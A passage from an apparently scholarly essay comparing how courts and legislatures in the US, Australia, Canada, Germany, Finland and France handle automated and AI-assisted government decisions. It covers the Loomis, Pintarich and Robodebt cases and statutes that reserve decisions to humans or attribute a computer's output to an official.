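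Claimants did better in the state courts. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that they could sue the state itself for damages under the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement. This gave the agency a strong financial reason to avoid repeating the error, but the court did not say who must decide whether a claimant has committed fraud.

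### Risk scores at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin. His sentencing report included high scores from COMPAS, a private company's program that rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime from one to ten. The judge mentioned the scores among other reasons for refusing probation, according to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula and that he was entitled to an individual sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* explains that COMPAS compares a defendant with a group of similar people and does not predict what that person will do.

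The court upheld his sentence but limited the use of the scores. Anyone who gives them to a judge must include warnings that the method is secret, that Wisconsin had not validated it, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates a disproportionate share of Black offenders as high-risk. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* reports that a judge may use a score to help set the terms of probation but not to justify a longer or shorter sentence. The judge must also give reasons that support the sentence without the score.

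This comes closer to a reservation rule than anything in the benefits cases, because a judge must be able to defend the sentence without the score. It is hard to enforce. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, points out in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score will still make a lenient sentence much less likely, other things being equal. A judge influenced by the score can usually cite something else in the file. The court also did not need to decide whether a program could sentence a defendant on its own, because a judge had sentenced Loomis.

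| Case | What the software did | Main legal ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K.W.* (Idaho) | Set care budgets | Due process | Improve and test the tool; fix the appeals |
| *Ledgerwood* (Arkansas) | Set hours of home care | Public notice of new rules | Algorithm barred until properly adopted |
| *Houston Federation of Teachers* | Scored teachers | Due process | Settlement restricting use of the scores |
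| *Loomis* (Wisconsin) | Scored defendants' risk | Due process | Use allowed, with warnings and limits |
| *Cahoo* (Michigan) | Found benefit fraud | Due process | Claim survived in 2019; last two officials immune in 2023 |
| *Bauserman* (Michigan) | Found benefit fraud | State due process clause | Damages available against the state |

### Claims that the wrong decision-maker decided

The Houston opinion describes the district as having "delegated" the scoring to SAS, but none of the teachers' four claims alleged unlawful delegation. They might have been able to argue it, because Texas courts limit delegation to private bodies under the state constitution. One factor those courts weigh is whether a public body meaningfully reviews what the private body does, and the district admitted that it did not check the scores.

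In 2023, Patti Cahoo and the other Michigan claimants made a more direct argument for human review. They said state and federal laws required agency representatives to examine claims, so officials should have known that automatic fraud findings were illegal. The Sixth Circuit said this was irrelevant, "True or not", because only the program's questionnaires and notices were still at issue. The majority also said it made no sense to let a program make fraud findings that depend on a person's intent, but this was a comment on policy. Other claimants can still make the statutory argument.

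Florida drivers have challenged red-light camera tickets directly on delegation grounds. State law authorised certain officers to issue the tickets. In the city of Hollywood, a private company chose which images to send to an officer, and when the officer clicked to accept them, the company's system produced and sent the ticket. A state appeals court held in *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014) that the city had unlawfully delegated its power. In *Jimenez v. State* (2018), the Florida Supreme Court approved a similar arrangement in Aventura because the company sorted the images under the city's guidelines and an officer decided whether to issue each ticket. In both cases the vendor's staff screened the images, so neither settles whether a city could delegate the judgment to software.

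A recent Medicare case raised the question of whether a contract required humans to make coverage decisions. Private insurers run many Medicare plans with public money. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2025), patients and their families alleged that UnitedHealth had used an AI program to cut off nursing care that doctors considered necessary. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff or doctors would make these decisions. The judge did not decide whether UnitedHealth had broken that promise.

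The challengers in Florida and Minnesota could point to wording that said who would decide. Someone in Eldridge's position could cite the statute that names the commissioner, but the agency would argue that the computer program is a tool the commissioner uses.

### When a language model writes the reasons

Most of these programs produced a number or a finding with little explanation. A language model can write several pages of reasons, so a court reviewing a federal decision for arbitrariness may have an adequate written explanation to examine.

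Ascher and Lewis, two lawyers at the legal advocacy group Governing for Impact, wrote *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* for a 2026 symposium on AI and the Administrative Procedure Act on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. They consider an agency that lets a model choose a regulation, justify it and answer the public's comments while officials only sign it. They first argue that such a regulation would often fail the test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), under which an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not intend, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. A model that invents a source or loses track of a long record can cause any of these faults. Courts already require agencies to explain and defend the mathematical models behind their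 rules. Ascher and Lewis would apply the same duty to language models, so an agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it tested the output and why it trusts the results.

An agency with good test results could meet that duty, and will find it easier as models improve. Ascher and Lewis's second argument is that the act requires people to deliberate, because it lets an agency make a rule only "after consideration" of what the public has submitted. This argument does not depend on models making errors. A DOGE proposal allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-written plan for repealing regulations, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. Ascher and Lewis think an agency that worked this way would have abandoned its duty to deliberate. They also quote an appeals court's view that responsibility for policy must remain "with the agency rather than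 the computer".

That phrase doesn't fully support their argument, because an agency could accept full responsibility for a rule that none of its officials had thought about. The argument from "consideration" is better, but the second *Morgan* case stops most challengers from finding out how much an official considered. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional. They also concede that agencies may never rubber-stamp on this scale, and cite a former general counsel of DOGE, who wrote on the same blog that human lawyers and policy experts will still have substantial work to do.

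In *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform doubts that courts can properly review such decisions. Salem argues that a model's stated reasons may not match its workings, that it may have learned from racist posts on social media, and that a vendor's licence may prevent the agency from examining the training data. An agency that relies on the model might therefore be relying on race without knowing it. Officials can also hide their real motives, and courts deal with this by checking that the agency followed a careful procedure. Salem thinks courts should be slower to accept that check when an agency uses AI, because agencies have to rely on people but not on AI. Officials also swear an oath, and the law protects them if they report wrongdoing.

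The point about training data applies equally to officials, who have read racist remarks too. The issue is whether race affected the decision, which is easier to test in a model than in an official. Salem's argument about vendors is stronger, since a court cannot evaluate tests that the licence forbids.

Both essays are mainly about regulations. In an individual case like Eldridge's, the court would ask whether substantial evidence supported the decision. If a model wrote a decision that he could work, with accurate citations to his medical reports and reasons for giving the psychiatrist's opinion more weight than his doctor's, it would probably survive, and the court would have no obvious reason to ask who had written it. A two-line refusal from a human official would be more likely to fail.

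### Procedural rights compared with a reservation rule

The *Eldridge* test depends heavily on accuracy, so proof that the budget tool failed up to 15% of Idaho's claimants helped their case greatly. Claimants facing a far more accurate tool would have a weaker case for human review. They would still be entitled to notice, reasons and a hearing. American courts have always assumed that a person would conduct the hearing, but none of the six rulings had to decide whether the law requires one.

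A rule reserving decisions to humans would apply regardless of the software's error rate, but an agency might comply in name only. In Idaho, a human hearing officer heard appeals but could not change a budget. Michigan put people back into its fraud process, but about half of the findings were allegedly still wrong. Agencies in both states could have cited this human involvement while claimants kept losing money to errors that only testing or proper notice would have exposed.

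Some scholars therefore prefer to strengthen procedure. Citron's 2008 article *Technological Due Process* proposed that automated systems record the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on a computer's finding. Huq goes further with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would let people demand a better machine without demanding a human decision-maker. A successful claim of this kind can help everyone the system affects, whereas an official who spots a mistake in one file may correct only that file. Judge Winmill's order, for example, covered a class of about 3,600 people, most of whom could not have managed an appeal alone.

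Procedural rights help only when somebody uses them. Many people in Michigan learned of the fraud findings only when the state took their tax refunds, and Idaho's participants were still waiting for a fair system eight years after they won their case. A rule requiring an official to examine every file before payments stopped would protect people who never complain, as long as the official had the time to read the file and the power to disagree with the algorithm.

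## Australia's Pintarich case and laws that treat a computer's output as an official's decision

In Britain, Australia and Canada, a challenge to a computer's decision can start from the common-law maxim that a delegate may not delegate (*delegatus non potest delegare*). Courts presume that when Parliament gives a power to a particular person or body, it wants that person or body to use it. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a London board with power to discipline dockworkers left suspensions to the port manager. The English Court of Appeal held the suspensions void, although the board could have imposed them itself.

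A statute's wording or purpose can override the presumption, as the Canadian law professor John Willis argued in an influential 1943 article. In the leading example, the British Ministry of Works requisitioned a factory from a food company called Carltona during the Second World War. A civil servant signed the order, and the minister had not considered the case. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), Lord Greene upheld the order because ministers' functions were "so multifarious" that no minister could attend to all of them personally. The official's decision was constitutionally the minister's own, and the minister had to answer to Parliament for it. Under this principle, the civil servant acts as the minister, so nothing has been delegated.

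Courts still sometimes find that Parliament meant only one particular official to make a decision. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because the law required the secretary of state to consider the detention order personally and a junior minister had signed it instead.

Lord Greene's reasons could partly extend to software. A minister cannot read every benefit claim, just as a minister could not personally requisition every factory, and can answer to Parliament for a bad program as well as for a bad official. But *Carltona* rests on the assumption that somebody in the department considered the case, and a court would have to stretch it to cover a decision that nobody considered. It is also of little use to bodies outside ministerial departments, such as the dock board. Counsel's *Good decision making*, an article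 on British welfare benefits, suggests that automating decisions without enough human oversight may be unlawful delegation.

An agency can avoid that argument by calling the program a tool, because using a tool isn't delegation. It then has to identify a person who used the tool to make a decision. In 2018 an Australian court held that nobody had made a decision, and the taxpayer suffered as a result.

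### The tax office's letter

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly $335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, wanted the tax paid before he considered the interest. Pintarich, who thought payment would end the whole matter, asked for the terms in writing to take to his bank.

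Celantano typed some details into a computer template, and the system produced a letter that went out before he had read it. In the letter the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that it said included estimated interest. The bank lent Pintarich the money and he paid on time. The office then refused to waive most of the remaining interest, and in 2016 it agreed to waive only part. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter, and could not use it again.

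All three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) agreed that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt. Pintarich still lost, because two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to waive interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had authority to waive all of it but wrongly believed his limit was $75,000, so he had left the question for later. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

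Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the majority's description of a decision was usually right but might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was doing the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. Celantano had authority, had Pintarich's request in front of him, and had deliberately caused the letter to go out. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking, and who has still made a decision, even if it was not the one he intended.

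Kerr also worried about letting agencies disown their letters by giving evidence of what their staff had been thinking. Pintarich's bank had also relied on the letter he received, and might have lent money because of it.

The case does not establish that an agency can always avoid being bound by a computer's mistake. Pintarich tried to argue on appeal that the letter was a binding contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on, but the court refused to hear those arguments because he had not raised them at trial.

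### When a human mind helps the state

In *Pintarich*, requiring a human decision protected the tax office, although people who support such a requirement usually expect it to protect the individual. The Australian majority did not hold the government to a letter its own system had generated, whereas the American court in the humanities case held the government to ChatGPT's answers.

The majority's test could also help a claimant. If a program ended Eldridge's disability benefit and no official had thought about his case, he could argue that there was no decision and his payments should continue. But the agency has the evidence of what its officials thought. The tax office could call Celantano as a witness, while Eldridge would not know whom to ask. He might also face the objection that a court cannot review a decision nobody made. The majority left room to answer that objection by distinguishing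 earlier cases in which courts had found a decision for the purposes of an appeal without requiring separate thought about it.

The majority also did not specify how much thinking is enough. Celantano failed the test because he had thought about the payment date but not about the interest. An official who approves four hundred terminations in an afternoon has at least concluded that the batch should go out, and a court might accept that as a mental process.

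### What a deeming clause does

Legislatures can remove these difficulties with a sentence. Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* allows an officer, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", to make decisions that belong to the secretary of state. The section covers Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and Personal Independence Payment, which helps disabled people with extra costs. It has no exception for decisions that need judgement. The department does not necessarily automate such decisions, but if it did, a British claimant could not win simply by showing that a computer had decided.

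The British clause lets the computer decide, but Australian clauses usually also attribute the decision to an official, which makes them deeming clauses in the strict sense. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for example, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and the Act treats each decision as the department head's own. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, count 46 provisions in federal statutes that, as of 2024, let computers make decisions. They object that Parliament added these provisions piecemeal, often with no safeguards.

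A clause of this kind displaces the maxim against delegation, because the maxim is only a presumption about what Parliament intends. It also makes *Carltona* unnecessary and stops a court from asking what any official was thinking. But it might not have helped Pintarich. The tax office had set up its template system to write letters, not to make decisions about interest, so a court could still have found there was no decision to attribute to anyone.

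The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments seeking new legislation, treats express authority as necessary whenever a system itself makes a decision under a statute. It also calls for a nominated person, usually a minister or agency head, to have ultimate responsibility for the decision, though that person does not have to see it.

### Robodebt

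Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, known as Robodebt, shows the limits of attributing a computer's output to an official. Social security payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. Like Michigan's MiDAS program, the scheme spread earnings evenly, so people appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they were out of work. The department would then demand repayment of benefits they had been entitled to.

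In 2019 the government conceded, in a case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato, that such an average was not enough to establish a debt. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Section 6A was already in force, but treating the program's work as the department head's did not make the claims lawful, because the department head had no power to claim those debts either, even if a clerk had calculated the average by hand.

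The same problem can arise when the law changes after an agency has automated it. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments. Parliament had changed the law, but the department had not updated its system.

### Deeming a state of mind

Australia went further in August 2026 with a law to cut the costs of the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) and change how it works. The scheme funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Parliament passed the law on 19 August, and the governor-general signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). Under its new provisions, what a computer program does is "treated, for all purposes," as the action of the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme. The provisions are close to a direct statutory answer to *Pintarich*. They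 cover the exercise of discretion, evaluative judgement and "a state of mind being formed", according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026).

Before a program may make a judgement under this power, the chief executive must publish a document listing the circumstances in which the answer is always the same. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer to detect, and a case that fits none of them goes to a human. In the memorandum's example, the program approves a claim for equipment because the item is below a price limit, on an approved list and consistent with the person's plan. It would be hard to fit a language model that weighed conflicting medical reports into this scheme, though an agency might use a language model to check whether an item was on the list.

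The chief executive in effect turns part of a discretion into rules and leaves the rest to people. Courts ordinarily object when an official with discretion applies a fixed rule without considering the individual case, which lawyers call fettering. The new provisions permit this in the listed circumstances. They also let the chief executive judge which circumstances are objective enough, and therefore how much of the discretion humans keep.

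For now the provisions mainly concern claims and payments, and the agency handles more than 660,000 of these a day. The minister may add others, subject to a parliamentary veto. Brennan and colleagues warned that this could in theory allow the whole scheme to be automated. They believed no Australian law had ever expressly authorised computers to make discretionary decisions, and they wanted a general ban with an exception for decisions that clearly benefit the person. In May they complained that all the government's examples were refusals. The July memorandum's equipment example is an approval, the kind of use they would accept.

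If the program gets something wrong, the chief executive may substitute a better decision and backdate it. Nobody else may use that power, so the old maxim against delegation applies more strictly to correcting automated decisions than to making them. Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck, and point out that a person cannot force the chief executive to consider a request. Existing rights of appeal remain, but an automated decision is not invalid merely because the chief executive failed to take reasonable steps to keep the program within the law, or because the agency failed to disclose that a computer made the decision.

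People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) asked Parliament to prohibit automated decisions instead. The House of Representatives added only a requirement to publish some arrangements seven days in advance. The Senate's later changes did not concern automation; the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises them.

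An agency can avoid all these conditions by keeping a human formally in charge, because under the memorandum a program that only recommends an outcome needs no special authority. Under a planned model for assessing support needs, staff would interview the disabled person but could not change the plan that a computer tool generated from the answers. They could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. Brennan and colleagues call this automation, since the human has no real power over the result. If they are right, the new law has a gap, because it regulates such a tool less closely than a program that formally makes the decision itself.

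### A general law, still to come

The Robodebt royal commission recommended in July 2023 that the government consider one consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, and in July 2026 it gave the attorney-general the job of developing a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Parliament authorised new automation in the NDIS before these general safeguards existed.

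Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a competing proposal on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would make a framework mandatory, with duties on transparency, human oversight and review. A narrower change to privacy law takes effect on 10 December 2026, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026). It will require agencies and many companies to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in significant automated decisions. This may help people discover that a computer was involved, but it does not reserve any decision for a human.

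### Canadian tribunals

Canadian courts apply the presumption against subdelegation especially strictly to discretionary powers and to powers that resemble a judge's, but they relax it for ministers. In *R v Harrison* (1977), the Supreme Court of Canada followed *Carltona* and let officials act for a provincial attorney general. Tribunal members cannot have others decide for them in this way, because the people who hear a case must decide it.

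Tribunal members may still get help with their decisions. In *IWA v Consolidated-Bathurst Packaging* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a labour board to discuss draft decisions at a meeting of all its members, provided the panel that had heard the case remained free to decide. In 1992, an Ontario appeal court similarly accepted that a lawyer could help a medical disciplinary committee draft its reasons. By analogy, a tribunal member could use a language model to find precedents or improve a draft, as long as the conclusion and the reasoning were the member's own.

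In *Tremblay v Quebec (Commission des affaires sociales)* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a tribunal's process for reviewing draft decisions was unfair because it put pressure on members to give up their own view. Noémie Tremblay wanted Quebec's welfare authorities to pay for her bandages and dressings, and the two members who heard her appeal drafted a decision in her favour. The tribunal routinely checked drafts for consistency, and its president disagreed with this one and sent it to a meeting of the full membership. One of the two members then changed sides, and the president broke the tie against her. A tribunal that ran every draft through an AI system, and made members justify any departure from its prediction, could face the same objection even if a member signed each decision.

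*Tremblay* also makes that objection easier to prove than it would be in the United States. The court let the tribunal's secretary testify about how drafts were handled, and held that the secrecy of a tribunal's deliberations must yield when there are valid reasons to suspect an unfair process. American courts presume that officials considered what they signed, and a claimant has to overcome that presumption.

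Canadian judges have shown little interest in the software, however, when a human officer has signed the decision. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit objected to Chinook, a program that immigration officers use to view and process applications. The Federal Court held that any use of artificial intelligence was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, which it reviewed for fairness and reasonableness as usual. That reasoning is adequate if the officer really considered the file, but the court did not examine how much the program had shaped the officer's view.

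Canadian legislation also expressly allows automation. Under the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, an officer may use an automated system to make a decision if the minister has made the system available, but a federal Treasury Board directive requires a human to make the final decision where the effects on people would be most serious. The Act's permission covers officers but not members of the Immigration and Refugee Board, the tribunal that hears asylum claims, so a program that decided those claims would need separate authority.

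## Germany, Finland and France: limits on automating public decisions

A parliament in Britain or Australia can set aside the maxim against delegation with one sentence in a statute. In Germany, Finland and France, the limits on delegating public power to private parties are constitutional, so ordinary statutes must comply with them. All three countries also restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. These restrictions mostly did not come from the limits on private power, so they provide little precedent for using delegation law to reserve decisions for humans. Germany's restriction came from a tax reform, Finland's from the principles of good administration and officials' liability, and France's from a duty to explain decisions.

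### The German patient and the company's nurses

Article 33(4) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, generally reserves the permanent exercise of sovereign powers to public servants who owe the state a special duty of loyalty. It is the nearest German equivalent of the American rule on inherently governmental functions, but it has constitutional force, and a person whose rights are affected can rely on it in court.

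In April 2008 nurses at a forensic psychiatric hospital in Haina, in the state of Hesse, forcibly secluded a patient after an aggressive outburst, then told the duty doctor. The hospital held offenders whom criminal courts had sent for treatment. Hesse had recently turned it into a non-profit company, and the patient argued that a company's employees had no right to seclude him.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) rejected his complaint, but on narrow grounds. It held that Article 33(4) still applies when the state hands work to a company, since otherwise the state could escape the rule by outsourcing. The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, but each needs a reason specific to the task. A general wish to save money is not enough, because it would justify an exception for every sovereign power. The more deeply an activity intrudes on people's rights, the harder an exception is to justify.

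Hesse's reason was that the forensic hospitals worked better in one group with ordinary psychiatric hospitals, which helped them recruit and train staff. The court accepted this partly because a public welfare association still owned the whole company, directly or indirectly, so no investor could gain by keeping patients longer or treating them more cheaply. The court cited the Israeli prison ruling on this point. The state ministry also kept extensive powers of supervision.

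The safeguard most relevant to automation was that only the head of the hospital, the deputies and the other senior doctors could make discretionary decisions that interfered with patients' rights. They stayed on the public payroll, although they did not have to be civil servants in the strict sense. At Haina, which had to maintain 407 treatment places, this group consisted of six doctors and a psychologist. Under Hesse's statute, nurses "may" order protective measures in an emergency, but the court thought this gave them hardly any discretion, because such measures are generally lawful only when necessary and the nurses had to inform the head immediately.

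The court also explained that official decisions get their democratic authority partly from how the decision-maker was appointed and partly from the laws and instructions that control the decision. Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Nobody appoints a computer program to an office, so by this reasoning laws and instructions would have to supply all the authority for its decisions. They could do that most convincingly where they dictate the result. German legislators later set almost exactly this limit on automated decisions, but for different reasons.

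### Section 35a and its origin in tax law

Germany has separate procedural codes for taxes, social benefits and general administration, and legislators try to keep them consistent. When a 2016 reform allowed tax offices to issue fully automated assessments, it also added parallel provisions to the other two codes. The provision for general administration, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, has applied since 1 January 2017, as Ludwigs and Velling note.

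Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), as reproduced by Lexmea, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An administrative act is a binding decision in an individual case. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegal building. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether the conditions are met at all, such as examiners have when marking an oral exam, and courts review these judgments only lightly.

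In *Germany*, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) find only a few practical examples of fully automated decisions, namely vehicle registration and notices demanding the public broadcasting fee. The broadcasting provision, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern), repeats the ban on full automation where the authority has discretion or a margin of assessment.

According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, legislators wanted section 35a to confirm that fully automated acts can exist, to limit them, and to let the legislature rather than agencies choose which procedures are suitable. Requiring a legal provision also helps Germany comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU rule on decisions based solely on automated processing. None of these purposes concerns Article 33(4), so section 35a arose independently of it, even though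 both section 35a and the 2012 ruling keep discretion with people.

A challenger could argue that an automated decision violates Article 33(4) because a program is not a public servant. The state would reply that it has entrusted the power to an office of public servants who use a program. The 2012 ruling does not settle this question. If a court did apply Article 33(4) to software, the state could not defend automation just by showing that it was cheaper than employing staff.

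German scholars have also discussed the question on which Pintarich lost in Australia, whether there can be a decision if nobody intended to make one. They point out that under German law some permits already take effect because an authority missed a deadline. Nobody intends to grant such a permit on that day, but it is valid because a statute provides for it.

Someone in Eldridge's position would not benefit from section 35a's ban on fully automating discretionary decisions, because social benefits fall under the social code, which permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The tax code has the same test. A tax return gets human review if the tax office's risk software flags it, an official picks it for a random check, or the taxpayer requests review in a special field on the form. The social code does not say how a claimant should request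 review, but it requires the agency to consider relevant facts that the claimant has supplied and the automated process would miss. The disagreement between doctors about whether Eldridge can work ought to be reason enough for an official to review his case, but he would depend on the agency to notice it.

The remedies for violating section 35a are modest. Most scholars whom Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer discuss think that an automated act without the necessary legal provision is unlawful but not void, and a court may disregard the error if it did not affect the result. If the law required someone to exercise discretion and nobody did, the fault is more serious and the act may be void.

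### Germany's plans for more automation

In October 2025 the German government adopted a modernisation agenda that, according to the industry association Bitkom, includes a legal basis for fully automated administrative acts. Section 35a has not changed as a result. A bill to cut red tape, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), would amend the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on early public participation but not section 35a. In a June progress report, the Bundesregierung (2026) said it aimed to bring another bill developing the act to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. The measures it listed for that bill include treating applications as complete, or as approved, once a deadline has passed.

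In July 2026 the German cabinet backed using AI to help process asylum applications, with humans making the final decision (Rhein-Zeitung, *Bundeskabinett*, 2026). Section 35a's conditions do not apply to this arrangement because the decision is only partly automated. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer observe that German law places few limits on systems that only recommend, although officials might stop using their discretion and accept whatever the system suggests. An agency that cannot meet section 35a's conditions can therefore avoid them by having an official sign the decision, and the section does not specify how much that official must do.

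### Finland's two constitutional rules

Under section 124 of *The Constitution of Finland* (1999), a public administrative task may be given to someone other than a public authority only by or under an act of Parliament. The transfer must be necessary to perform the task appropriately and must not endanger basic rights, legal remedies or good administration. Tasks that involve a significant exercise of public power may go only to public authorities. A Finnish city could hire a company to run a help desk for benefit claimants if it met those conditions, but Parliament could not give a company independent power to use substantial force against people.

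Section 118 makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of what they do in office. Anyone whose rights are violated or who suffers a loss through an unlawful official act may demand that the official be punished, and may claim damages from the official or the public body. The same applies to private people who perform public tasks. A company's employee who takes over public work can therefore be prosecuted for doing it unlawfully, but a computer program cannot.

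Finland has no constitutional court. Instead, the Constitutional Law Committee, whose members are MPs, reviews bills before they pass. It takes evidence from law professors, and Parliament treats its conclusions as binding. In 2018 it considered a bill that would have let the Finnish Immigration Service decide cases automatically unless the nature of the case, a child's best interests or some other special reason required a person to decide. The committee required more precise wording, and the bill lapsed before the 2019 election.

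The new government's version limited automation to cases that the agency could decide without hearing the applicant, mainly favourable decisions and lapsed applications. The agency would have to publish its algorithm, and its director-general would be responsible for every automated decision. The committee objected again in a 2019 statement (official Swedish text: Grundlagsutskottet, *Utlåtande GrUU 7/2019 rd*).

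The committee did not object to the aims of automation, but thought it unsuitable for decisions that require wide discretion. According to the bill's explanatory notes, a person would always assess matters such as whether an applicant had enough to live on or posed a risk to public order, but the bill itself contained no such limit. The committee wanted automation confined to granting requests that affected nobody else, unless the bill listed further situations in which the agency had no discretion.

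The committee's sharpest criticism concerned the director-general's liability. The bill suggested that only the director-general could be liable, and it left unclear which of the director-general's own acts a court could punish when a computer had decided without direct supervision. The committee called the arrangement imaginary and artificial. Australian statutes use a very similar arrangement when they treat a program's decisions as those of a department head. The Finnish committee instead required that liability rules match what officials actually do, and that people supervise the automated process closely enough to control it legally.

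The committee based these conclusions mainly on section 118 and on section 21, which guarantees good administration and legal protection. It also cited section 2, which requires public power to have a basis in law, and, on publishing algorithms, section 12, which covers access to official documents. It understandably did not rely on section 124, which covers delegating public tasks to outsiders, because the Immigration Service would have kept its task and run the system itself. Finland's rule on automated decisions therefore arose independently of its delegation rule, though both protect good administration and legal remedies. Section 124 could still matter if an agency let a company run the system and choose its criteria.

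### From the tax office to the 2023 law

Maija Sakslin, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman whom the committee had also heard, reviewed the tax administration's automated procedure after complaints about mistaken tax decisions. In November 2019 she found that the procedure, which was already in use, did not meet the Constitution's requirements. No statute authorised it precisely enough, and automated assessments were only indirectly linked to any responsible official. Hirvonen (2022) cites the decision alongside the committee's statements, which raised the same concerns. An ombudsman cannot annul a tax assessment, so her decision put pressure on legislators but did not stop the system.

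AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) found that authorities across Finland were automating decisions, or planning to, under pressure to do more with less money, while the law still needed changes. The committee had asked the government to stop proposing separate rules for each agency and prepare a general law. Vainio, Tarkka and Jaatinen (2020) took up that work for the justice ministry in *Assessment memorandum on the need to regulate automated decision-making within public administration*. According to an expert statement published by Eduskunta (2022), the Finnish parliament, the resulting bill originated in the committee's 2019 statement.

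Finland's law on automated administrative decisions took effect on 1 May 2023. An agency may decide a case automatically if the case contains nothing that the agency has identified in advance as needing individual consideration. If it does, an official must assess that part first, and the computer may then finish the case. People must write the computer's rules in advance, which excludes a system that learns its own criteria from past files. Anyone who receives an unfavourable automated decision must normally be able to request a free review by a person. The agency must also disclose that the decision was automated.

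Companion provisions require the agency to document and test the process, monitor its quality and formally decide to put it into use. Officials can then be liable for how they wrote, tested or approved the rules. This is a sensible answer to the committee's complaint about the director-general, because it attaches liability to work that somebody actually did. But it also means that officials answer for preparing the rules rather than for each decision. If a program wrongly ended Eldridge's benefit because of an unusual combination of facts, and staff had written and tested its rules carefully, perhaps nobody would have acted unlawfully enough to be punished. He would still have a review in which a person had to consider his case.

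### France: street cameras and airlines

The French ban on delegating police powers comes from Article 12 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which is part of French constitutional law. The article provides for a public force that serves everyone, not the private interests of those who control it. In March 2011 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, relied on this article to strike down provisions that would have let private operators run street cameras and view the footage for public authorities. The Council held that the provisions could delegate general police powers to private persons.

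Air France invoked the ban in 2021. French law requires airlines to take back foreign passengers who are refused entry at the border, and the company complained that this made it police passengers who resisted. In October the Council described the ban for the first time as a principle inherent in France's constitutional identity, a status that allows the Council to enforce it even against a statute that only carries out an EU directive. It ruled against Air France because the border authorities alone decide to send someone back, and the airline only has to provide the transport, without guarding or restraining anyone.

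Both cases concern who may watch and coerce people. Neither would help a claimant if a state computer stopped their benefit, because stopping a payment is not general policing and the state has not given that power to a private person.

### France: algorithms that rewrite their own rules

In 2018 French legislators used an option in the GDPR to let the administration base individual decisions solely on an algorithm in more circumstances. A group of senators challenged the provision, arguing among other things that it would lead the administration to abandon its power to an algorithm, and that some algorithms could change the rules they applied.

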